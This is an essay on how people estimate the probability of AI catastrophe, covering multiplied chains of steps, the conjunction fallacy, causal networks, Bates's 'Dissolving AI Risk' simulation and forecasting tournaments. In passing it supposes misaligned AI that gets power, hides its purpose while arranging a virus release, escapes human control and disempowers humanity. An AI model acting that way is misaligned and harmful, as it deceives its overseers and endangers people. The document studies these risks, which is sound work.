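Silver does not seem to have judged the later stages on the assumption that Trump had passed the earlier ones. In August 2015 he was probably asking whether the candidate he saw then, one about to fade, could collect enough delegates in the spring. But a Trump who had already won the early contests would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver believed. Silver certainly knew the rule about conditional probabilities, but knowing it may not be enough, because people seem to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

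Suppose someone considers Grace's four links separately and gives each of them 0.5. The product is 6%. They then go through the links again in order. Very capable AI still gets 0.5. If it exists, companies probably built it to work without supervision, so they raise the probability that it has goals to 0.7. If it has goals, they came from training methods that developers only partly understand, so bad goals get 0.8. If the goals are bad and nobody has corrected them, people are probably not watching these systems closely enough to stop them, so the last link also gets 0.8. Now the total is

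0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 22%

The person has learned nothing new about AI, but their estimate has more than tripled.

Assuming that the earlier steps happen does not always make the later ones more likely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares and Carlsmith discuss what would happen after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning and predicted that it would not even lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but he thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, the result could be research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. In that case, assuming a disaster makes the next step towards permanent disempowerment less likely. Soares agreed that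 such a disaster might alert people to the danger, but he thought few AI systems would be capable of doing that much harm but not more.

### Steps that the outcome can skip

Silver multiplied by 0.5 for the last of his six stages, a fight at the convention. Trump won enough delegates beforehand, so the fight never took place and he did not need to win it.

The same mistake lowers an estimate for AI whenever disaster can happen although one of the links is false. Take four links at 0.5 again, and suppose the third is only a help. If it holds, the probability of the final step is 0.5, and if it fails, disaster still follows with a probability of 0.25. The total is then

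0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 9.4%

instead of 6%. There may also be routes that do not pass through the chain at all. If a chain gives 5% and an independent route that nobody listed also has a 5% chance, the probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. It falls slightly short of 10% because both could happen.

Soares thought Carlsmith's premises missed some routes of this kind, mainly people deploying a dangerous system by accident, along with strange events that break a premise in a way nobody foresaw. Carlsmith replied that such cases did not seem to him to make up anything close to half of the risk. If they did make up half, his 5% would become 10%, which would be an important correction but would explain only a small part of the gap between his figure and Soares's 77%. Most of that gap comes from the probabilities they give to the steps they both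 accept.

### Reluctance to give probabilities near 1

People who are unsure about a step tend to choose a number near the middle of the scale. Soares pointed out that if they try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the total will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the steps are about. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's six-step estimate of 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. The worry is reasonable, because a total of 5% implies a typical probability of about 0.61 per step, which is near the middle of the scale. But someone who had thought hard about each premise and was still unsure would give the same numbers.

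The effect is greatest when the steps are nearly certain. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance, all ten happen about 90% of the time. Someone who caps each step at 90% gets 35%, and someone who caps each at 80% gets 11%.

People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to setting the probability of each step too low. In March 2016 the market gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention after that. Both figures would have sounded rash without a market to support them. Soares suspected that he had made the same mistake when his quick estimates for all six of Carlsmith's premises gave 69%, compared with 77% from his own three claims. He had rounded everything to the nearest five percentage points, which could account for part of the difference.

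Yudkowsky advises against ever using this style of reasoning, which he calls "a doomed methodology". That seems too strong. Careful forecasters often break a question into parts, and people who judge a complicated outcome all at once also make errors, many of them in the opposite direction.

### Detailed stories

An event with two parts cannot be more probable than either part alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge as if it could be, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. Their median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. The second number should have been at least as large, since every word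 in the first group also belongs to the second, but words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily.

The best-known experiment concerns a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who worked against discrimination as a student. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. On average they ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman tested students with no training in statistics, students who had taken one or more courses, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. They also used a similar problem about a dull accountant who might play jazz. In all twelve comparisons, the participants ranked the combination above its less likely part.

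Some critics think that people who see both statements read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". But Tversky and Kahneman also found the result when they showed the combination to some participants and its separate parts to others.

*Conjunction Fallacy* reports the same pattern among professional forecasters in 1982. One group's average estimate of the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 was 0.14%. Another group's average estimate of the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break was 0.47%. The paper concludes that extra details can make an event seem more plausible even though they make it less probable. In the second group's defense, the mention of Poland may have alerted them to a likely cause of a break. If so, the first group's mistake was failing to think of it.

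A story in which an AI system hires a laboratory to make a virus, hides its purpose and releases the virus can seem more likely than the bare claim that AI causes human extinction, even though that claim covers this story and every other way it could happen. Similarly, a detailed, reassuring account of how a treaty, inspections and better training methods keep everybody safe may seem more likely than survival actually is. Multiplication is a good defence against both errors because each added detail lowers the overall probability.

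### Combined events and long lists

In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time, to betting on a single red from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has a chance of only 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Most people also preferred the single draw at 50% to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

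The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and do not move far enough from it. The true chances differ by only about two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size. For AI, the same errors would make a chain of likely steps seem likelier than it is and a repeated small danger seem too small. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year would amount to a 39.5% chance over fifty years, and many people would probably guess much less.

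People can also make the opposite mistake with lists, by giving each route its own probability and adding them up. In experiments that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described in 1994, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. When students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total was 73%. For unnatural causes the average was 32%, but separate figures for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. Tversky and Koehler's explanation, called support theory, is that people judge the description of an event and not just the event. "Unpacking" a description into parts reminds them of possibilities and makes each one seem to deserve some probability.

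Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% probability could easily assign 2% each to engineered viruses, hijacked weapons, a gradual loss of control, an AI-backed dictatorship and "something else", for a total of 10%. The experiments do not show that 10% is the worse estimate. Unpacking brought the students' estimates for natural causes of death closer to the truth, since these account for more than nine in ten American deaths, but it moved their estimates for unnatural causes further away. A longer list may remind someone of a real danger, or it may only prompt them to assign probability to more items.

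The routes on such a list also affect one another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that measures against one bad scenario can make another worse. Allowing only governments and trusted companies to use the best models might prevent misuse, for example, but would also concentrate power. Cutting one entry from 3% to 1% therefore doesn't necessarily lower the total by two percentage points.

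### Whether doom or survival needs more to go right

In a conjunctive model of risk, disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it can be no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model and Soares's view as an example of a disjunctive one. It adds that both kinds of model are simplifications, because a real disaster might follow if A and B are both true, or if C is true.

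Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by also stating his argument positively, so that humanity survives if any premise is false. Soares did not think this helped, because someone who gives even odds to each of six ways to survive will conclude that survival has a 63 in 64 chance, which is equivalent to the original 1 in 64 chance of doom. He thought a fair test should start from what survival requires. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said were not his own numbers, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

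Carlsmith answered that the result depends almost entirely on the claim that survival needs all three. People might solve an easy problem in ten years, or a mediocre research culture might be good enough. If all three conditions guarantee survival but people also have a 30% chance without them, the probability becomes

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 46%

This is the mistake of treating an optional step as required, and here it makes the future look too bleak.

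Carlsmith also argued that some claims do need many things to happen. One example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and that shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you. Anyone who refuses to split this into parts is likely to miss how improbable it is. He thought the same could be true of less obvious cases, such as a very specific forecast about a technology. The skill is to find the steps an argument needs and add no others. For AI he thought there were at least two, that AI has to be built and that everybody then has to die as a result, and he regarded three as close to the minimum. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought that survival was conjunctive and that Carlsmith had treated it as disjunctive.

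People can make disjunctive arguments about a single link too. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, lists advantages such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough for an AI scientist or engineer to outperform humans quickly. If there are five such advantages and each has an independent 30% chance of being enough, the probability that at least one is enough is 83%. But all five may depend on one assumption, for example that better thinking leads to practical results without years of experiments. If that assumption has a 40% chance of being true and none of the advantages is enough without it, the combined probability cannot exceed 40%, however long the list is.

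The chain rule is a theorem, so any error in these arguments must be in the inputs or the list of steps. Soares is right that middling probabilities push the product of a long chain towards zero, and that inverting the same chain does not test it. But calling doom disjunctive does not justify a high figure, because middling probabilities for a long list of routes to doom push the total towards 1 just as strongly. Carlsmith is right that the number of steps should depend on the subject. He and Soares still disagree about how many things survival requires, and no rule about how to set out an argument can settle that.

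### Causes that affect several links

One cause can affect many links, but a chain shows each cause affecting only the next. If governments and companies handle AI carelessly, they may build it sooner, train it badly and fail to notice when it misbehaves. A causal network, also called a Bayesian network, can represent this. It is a diagram with arrows from each cause to everything it directly affects, and a table for each item giving its probability for every combination of its causes.

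Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI carelessly. If it does, each of the four links has a probability of 0.8, and if it does not, each has a probability of 0.2. Taken separately, every link then has a probability of 0.5, and a person who multiplies these figures gets 6%. The network treats the two cases separately and adds them:

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21%

Nearly all of the 21% comes from the careless case. Someone who saw the first three links come true could be 98% sure that the world was careless, so they should give the last link a probability of 0.79. The conditional probabilities of the four links, in order, are 0.5, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79, close to the figures that gave 22% earlier.

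A chain with those four numbers gives the same answer as the network, so it is mathematically sound, but its numbers are hard to guess. Most people would find it easier to say how likely carelessness is and what would follow from it than to estimate 0.79 directly. A network also makes it easier to handle a cause that has opposite effects. For example, more capable AI might help researchers give it good goals but also be harder to stop if they failed.

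Carlsmith similarly suggested that if Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should ask directly whether he was one, while allowing that he could win even if he wasn't. For AI, the shared factors he proposed included very fast progress, general incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. Some pairs of steps share no important cause, and inventing one would make the total probability too high.

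Networks also need more guesses. If five causes, each either present or absent, affect an outcome, its probability table has 2⁵ = 32 rows. Logic may fill in many of them with zeros, but somebody has to judge the rest, and combining those guesses by computer doesn't correct the bad ones.

### Checks on a chain

Before multiplying, a person can write down a direct estimate of the whole outcome. If it differs greatly from the product, at least one of the two is wrong, but the gap does not show which. The product may be too low because its inputs are middling, or the direct estimate may be too high because a vivid story influenced it. As with Grace's tree, the person should change an input only if it looks wrong on its own.

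Estimating a second chain of steps, this one leading to survival, can reveal that some steps are not necessary. Suppose somebody gets 5% for doom from one chain and 22.5% for survival from the other. Every future must end in doom or survival, but these estimates add up to only 27.5%. In the remaining 72.5% of futures, at least one step in each chain fails. The person has to decide how those futures end, which usually means admitting that some of the steps were optional.

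Merging neighbouring steps tests whether the number of steps affects the estimate. If splitting the argument into more steps lowered the estimate, the merged version should give a higher probability. Carlsmith's three-premise version did not, which is weak evidence that the number of steps did not keep his total low.

Finally, a person can add a branch for routes to catastrophe outside the chain. An easy way to include it is to estimate what share of all AI catastrophes would follow the chain, then divide the chain's total by that share. If the chain gives 5% and would account for four fifths of catastrophes, the overall figure is 6.25%. If it would account for only half, the figure is 10%. People tend to make this branch too small. In experiments published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start.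 When they left out several major causes, participants should have moved all of those causes' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Naming a few possible routes before choosing a number may help, though a longer list can also push the estimate too high.

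## Uncertainty about the links and about the argument

Someone who gives a link in a chain a probability of 0.5 may have good grounds for that figure, or may think the right figure is either very high or very low without knowing which. Multiplying single numbers treats both cases the same. Giving each link a range shows the difference and can also change the overall probability.

Suppose a person thinks that someone who understood AI much better would give each of Grace's four links a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and considers the two equally likely. The average for each link is then 0.5. If the links vary independently, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the others, there are sixteen equally likely combinations.

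| Links at 0.9 | Combinations (out of 16) | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 | 7.29% |
| Four | 1 | 65.61% |

The mean is 6.25%, the same as multiplying 0.5 four times, but the median is only 0.81%. Almost two thirds of the mean comes from the one combination in which every link is at 0.9. So when links are independent, using ranges does not change the mean and only shows how unevenly the danger is spread across the combinations.

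The four links might instead be high together or low together, perhaps because they all depend on how carefully people handle AI. The chain then has a probability of 65.61% if they are high and 0.01% if they are low, so the mean is about 33%. This is more than five times the total for independent links, even though each link has the same range as before. Raising any one independent link to 100% would only double the total, to 12.5%.

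As with the careless world in the causal network, the chain rule also gives 33% if the person judges each link assuming the earlier ones came true.

### ‘Dissolving’ AI Risk

One attempt to use ranges in an AI chain borrowed its method from research on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that people who put single numbers into the equation become far too confident that aliens exist.

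In a simplified example from Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make it extremely rare. They also collected published estimates of the real factors, picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them and repeated this many times. About 30% of the results implied that we are probably alone in the galaxy.

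*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applies the second method to AI. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people built AGI. The essay uses Carlsmith's structure but assumes that AGI exists and adds a link to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI system to cause. Bates recruited 42 respondents from websites where AI risk is a common subject and asked them for a probability for each link. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

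| Link (each assumes AGI and the links above it) | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
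| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Average answer when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

So far the result is close to the Future Fund's. Bates then simulated 5,000 imaginary respondents by picking one real person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplying the six answers. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. The essay's headline figure, an average of all 5,000, is 1.6%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

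The results bunch at the low end because the answers are multiplied together, so the product can't be higher than the lowest answer. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise that figure.

### Which average to act on

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the appropriate root and converts the result back into a probability. This method gives tiny probabilities much more influence than an ordinary mean does. For the sixteen combinations of Grace's links, it gives 0.9%, compared with an ordinary mean of 6.25%. The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 results was about 9.6%.

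A commenter on the essay used a bet to show why the ordinary mean is the right one for decisions. A player tosses a fair coin and then a second coin, which is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The player gains $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which implies an average loss of about $11. Someone who plays a thousand times, with a newly chosen second coin each time, will win about 250 times and end up about $5,000 ahead, so a player who relied on the geometric mean would be wrong to decline the bet.

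The same reasoning applies to the expected loss from a catastrophe. If the risk is p₁ with probability w₁ and p₂ with probability w₂, and the catastrophe would cost L, the expected loss is

w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)L

which is the ordinary mean of the risk multiplied by L.

The alien calculation does not justify a lower figure either. It estimates the chance that any of 100 billion stars has intelligent life, and uncertainty about the factors affects all the stars at once. AI catastrophe on Earth is more like intelligent life at one particular star. In the simplified example, the chance of life at that star is one in a billion whether each factor is a single number or a range.

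Bates replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, but put more weight on the claim that every average misleads. For example, the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that ordered trousers to fit the average would sell none. That is a good reason to look at the whole distribution when one can learn more before choosing, as a shop can by looking at its customers. A government that has to act before it knows the risk still needs the mean to calculate its expected loss.

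### Combining answers from different people

The simulation also treats people's answers to different questions as unrelated. Another commenter imagined that Aida gives 10% to each of six links and Bjorn gives 99% to each. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks each answer at random from one of the two, every link averages 54.5% and the mean total falls to 2.6%. Most of the simulated respondents mix Aida's answers with Bjorn's, although no real person in the example does.

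Bates later repeated the calculation with each respondent's six answers kept together, which lets us separate the effect of mixing answers from the effect of the average.

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the ordinary mean. Switching from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean lowers the estimate by much more, so the choice of average explains most of the fall to 1.6%. The simulation did not contribute to the 9.6% either, because when links are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Bates got 9.7% by multiplying the ordinary means of the six links directly.

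Bates defended the mixing by checking how strongly people's answers to different questions were correlated. The correlation was greater than chance would explain, but most of it involved the question about alignment, and merging similar links still left many results at the low end. Bates accepted that strongly correlated inputs would break the method. Whether to preserve a correlation depends on its cause. Mixing removes some bias if gloomy people write high numbers everywhere, but it discards information if they have noticed that careless development makes several links likely.

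The low headline figure also depends on a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Nearly all respondents had put the overall risk above 1.6% when asked directly, so the headline figure does not describe what they believed.

Even without these problems, disagreement between people is a poor measure of any one person's uncertainty. Suppose everyone in one survey is certain that survival depends on the toss of a fair coin. In a second survey, everyone thinks the risk is either 1% or 99%, depending on how hard alignment is, and has no idea which. Everyone in both surveys will answer 50%, so neither survey shows any spread, although the people in the second are extremely uncertain about the risk. People can also disagree widely while each is sure of their own figure. Bates's "low-risk worlds" are combinations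 of opinions, and it takes a further argument to show that the real world is as likely to match one combination as another.

### The same ranges with several routes to disaster

The bunching at the low end also requires a chain. Suppose instead that there are four independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. The results mirror those of the first example, with a mean risk of 93.75% and a median of 99.19%, so most combinations give an extremely high risk. If the four routes are high or low together, the mean falls to 67%, whereas the same dependence raises the mean for a chain.

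Several commenters therefore thought that Bates's result mainly reflected the choice of Carlsmith's structure. Bates replied that the people who favoured several routes had not published a model with numbers, and that the effect would remain wherever a few steps must all happen, even with alternative routes before or after them. The lack of a published alternative explains why the essay used only one structure, but an unpublished one can still be correct. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the structure needed separate treatment, and applied the 1.6% only to disasters in which AI escapes human control. The claim that most of the probability lies in low-risk worlds depends on the chain being roughly the right model.

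### Whether a probability can have a probability

Some readers objected to the whole idea of attaching probabilities to levels of risk. If someone gives 40% to "this candidate has a 70% chance of winning" and 60% to "this candidate has a 45% chance of winning", then their credence in a win is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 55%

and it is hard to see what the two separate figures add.

A probability about a probability adds something when the inner probability refers to a separate fact. For a bent coin, that fact can be the share of heads in a very long run of tosses. Nobody can rerun the arrival of AI, so the most useful reading there is the credence a person would have after learning some particular fact. In Bates's example, a house seems to have a 10% risk of fire each year. The owner then hears that the risk is 50% for any house wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for any other house.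 If the chance that Smith wired this house is about 18%, the owner's credence in a fire is still 10%, but it is now useful to find out who did the wiring.

Suppose that a fire would cost £200,000, and that rewiring costs £15,000 and cuts any house's risk of fire to 1%. Over one year, an owner who cannot find out who did the wiring should rewire, because this prevents an expected loss of £18,000, for a gain of £3,000. An owner who can find out first will rewire only if Smith did the work, in which case the gain is £83,000. The chance of that is 18%, so the expected gain is about £15,000, and the information is worth about £12,000. If every house had a 10% risk, the information would be worth nothing.

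A range also shows how far a number should move on new evidence. Suppose two people both put AI catastrophe at 10%. The first would say 10% however hard alignment turned out to be. The second sees a 20% chance that alignment is hard, with a 46% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it is easy, with a 1% risk. An experiment then gives a result four times as likely if alignment is hard. The second person should now think hard and easy equally likely, which raises their figure to 23.5%, while the first person stays at 10%. The opposite result would have lowered the second person's figure. Before the experiment, the possible changes average out to zero, so a wide range is no reason to raise or lower today's number.

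Bates used the simulation to look for the questions that best separated high-risk results from low-risk ones. One important question was whether a misaligned system could go on to disempower nearly everyone. The experts and the other respondents also differed most on this link, and it was one of the main sources of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Bates suggested that research into whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary precautions.

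This advice depends on what the range represents. One commenter imagined a survey in which a quarter of experts say safe AI is no harder to build than unsafe AI, while three quarters say safe AI is practically impossible. Those answers could reflect disagreement about a fixed fact of computer science, in which case safety work may achieve little either way. The same answers could also reflect disagreement about whether powerful AI will be available to everyone or only to well-funded developers with safety teams. Policy can affect that, so safety work could then be extremely valuable.

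### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these ranges take some chain or list of routes for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined the possibility that the argument behind an estimate is unsound. They were writing about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A report that gives such a disaster a probability of one in a billion has really given its probability on the assumption that the report contains no serious mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

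P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and a reader is 90% sure that the argument is sound. If it is not, the reader would put the risk at 5%. The result is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.59%

which is about six times the headline figure. Most of it comes from the second term, so the reader's opinion of the argument matters more than the number the argument produced.

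| Estimate if the argument is sound | After allowing for a 10% chance that it is not |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 90.4% |

The correction pulls every estimate towards the 5% the reader would fall back on. An estimate of 10% hardly changes, but one of 99.9% falls to about 90%, which raises the chance of survival from one in a thousand to nearly one in ten. Extreme confidence in either direction therefore requires extreme confidence in the argument. Thorstad's 0.00002% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% would both change a great deal, unless the two men had already allowed for being wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, so the correction to most published figures is modest.

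Serious errors are common enough to matter even in the exact sciences. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in a theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Arguments about AI can fail in the same ways. The theory that advanced AI will behave like a goal-directed agent may be mistaken, a chain may leave out an important route, and the published version of Grace's tree gave 12% where the inputs imply 1.2%.

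Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety case for an American accelerator used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a particular disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was unsound, which is more than a million times the stated risk. Critics did find a flaw in the argument after the accelerator had been running for five years. They corrected it and still found the risk to be very low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist discussing a later accelerator spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that by itself.

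The hardest number to choose is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which should not automatically be 50%, or even 5%. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* considers Bob, who buys a lottery ticket. The usual account of how lotteries work may be wrong, and somebody may have fixed the draw, but that gives no reason to think they fixed it for Bob, so his chance of winning stays the same. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Dropping it might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it. With AI there are specific mechanisms to worry about, so the probability of disaster if a safety argument fails should be higher than Bob's chance of winning if the usual account of lotteries is wrong. People who already disagree about AI will still choose different fallback figures, and the formula cannot be used to determine which is right.

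A second argument can reduce the uncertainty if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose two independent arguments both put catastrophe at 0.1%, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is 1%, and the corrected figure drops from 0.59% to about 0.15%. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used three arguments this way, each covering the possibility that the previous ones had failed. Independence is harder to achieve with AI, because many of the arguments share assumptions and would fail together if those assumptions were false. Many arguments for safety assume that future systems will resemble present ones, and many arguments for doom assume that developers will not be able to correct a system's goals.

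## Disagreement, pooling and track records

People who estimate the chance of catastrophe may share assumptions, so ten estimates of 10% may be little more informative than one. To learn from conflicting estimates, a reader has to know why people disagree, how far their evidence overlaps, and whether any of them has a relevant track record. Much of the evidence on these questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose work began with a tournament in 2022.

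### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. They refined their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI.

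A prize for accurate extinction forecasts would have encouraged dishonest answers. Nobody could collect it if extinction happened, so a forecaster who cares only about the money should say 0% whatever they believe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers therefore paid participants mostly for making arguments that persuaded others, correctly forecasting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and guessing what other participants would forecast.

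Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

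The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, the experts' probability is 200 times the superforecasters', although both groups thought extinction by then very unlikely.

Different expectations about timing explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

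Four months of discussion changed participants' forecasts very little. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. It is easier to reason that way when forecasts won't be tested for decades. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is suggestive, but someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans should also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The explanation would also apply to the superforecasters, who barely changed their forecasts either.

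Some participants gave a simpler explanation, that they had hardly debated. In comments on Astral Codex Ten, one recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another thought most of the people worried about AI had a shallow grasp of machine learning, while other readers thought the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for concern. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent cause. The experts' median may therefore differ from that of AI researchers in general.

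### Two months of organised argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show they can describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%.

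The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, the sceptics' median probability had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

The debate explains little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability to an AI takeover that would not count as an existential catastrophe under the project's rules. Those rules required extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million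 years. Permanent disempowerment of a large and prosperous population would not qualify, so the estimates cover fewer outcomes than many people's p(doom). The direction of the sceptics' shift is unclear, because their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose.

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap does not show how much experts and forecasters usually disagree. The project was useful mainly for testing four explanations of why such people continue to disagree.

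Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had not engaged or did not understand each other. Participants put in many hours and could summarise the opposing arguments well. More hours might still have helped, but 80 hours is far more than most people who state a p(doom) will ever spend listening to the other side.

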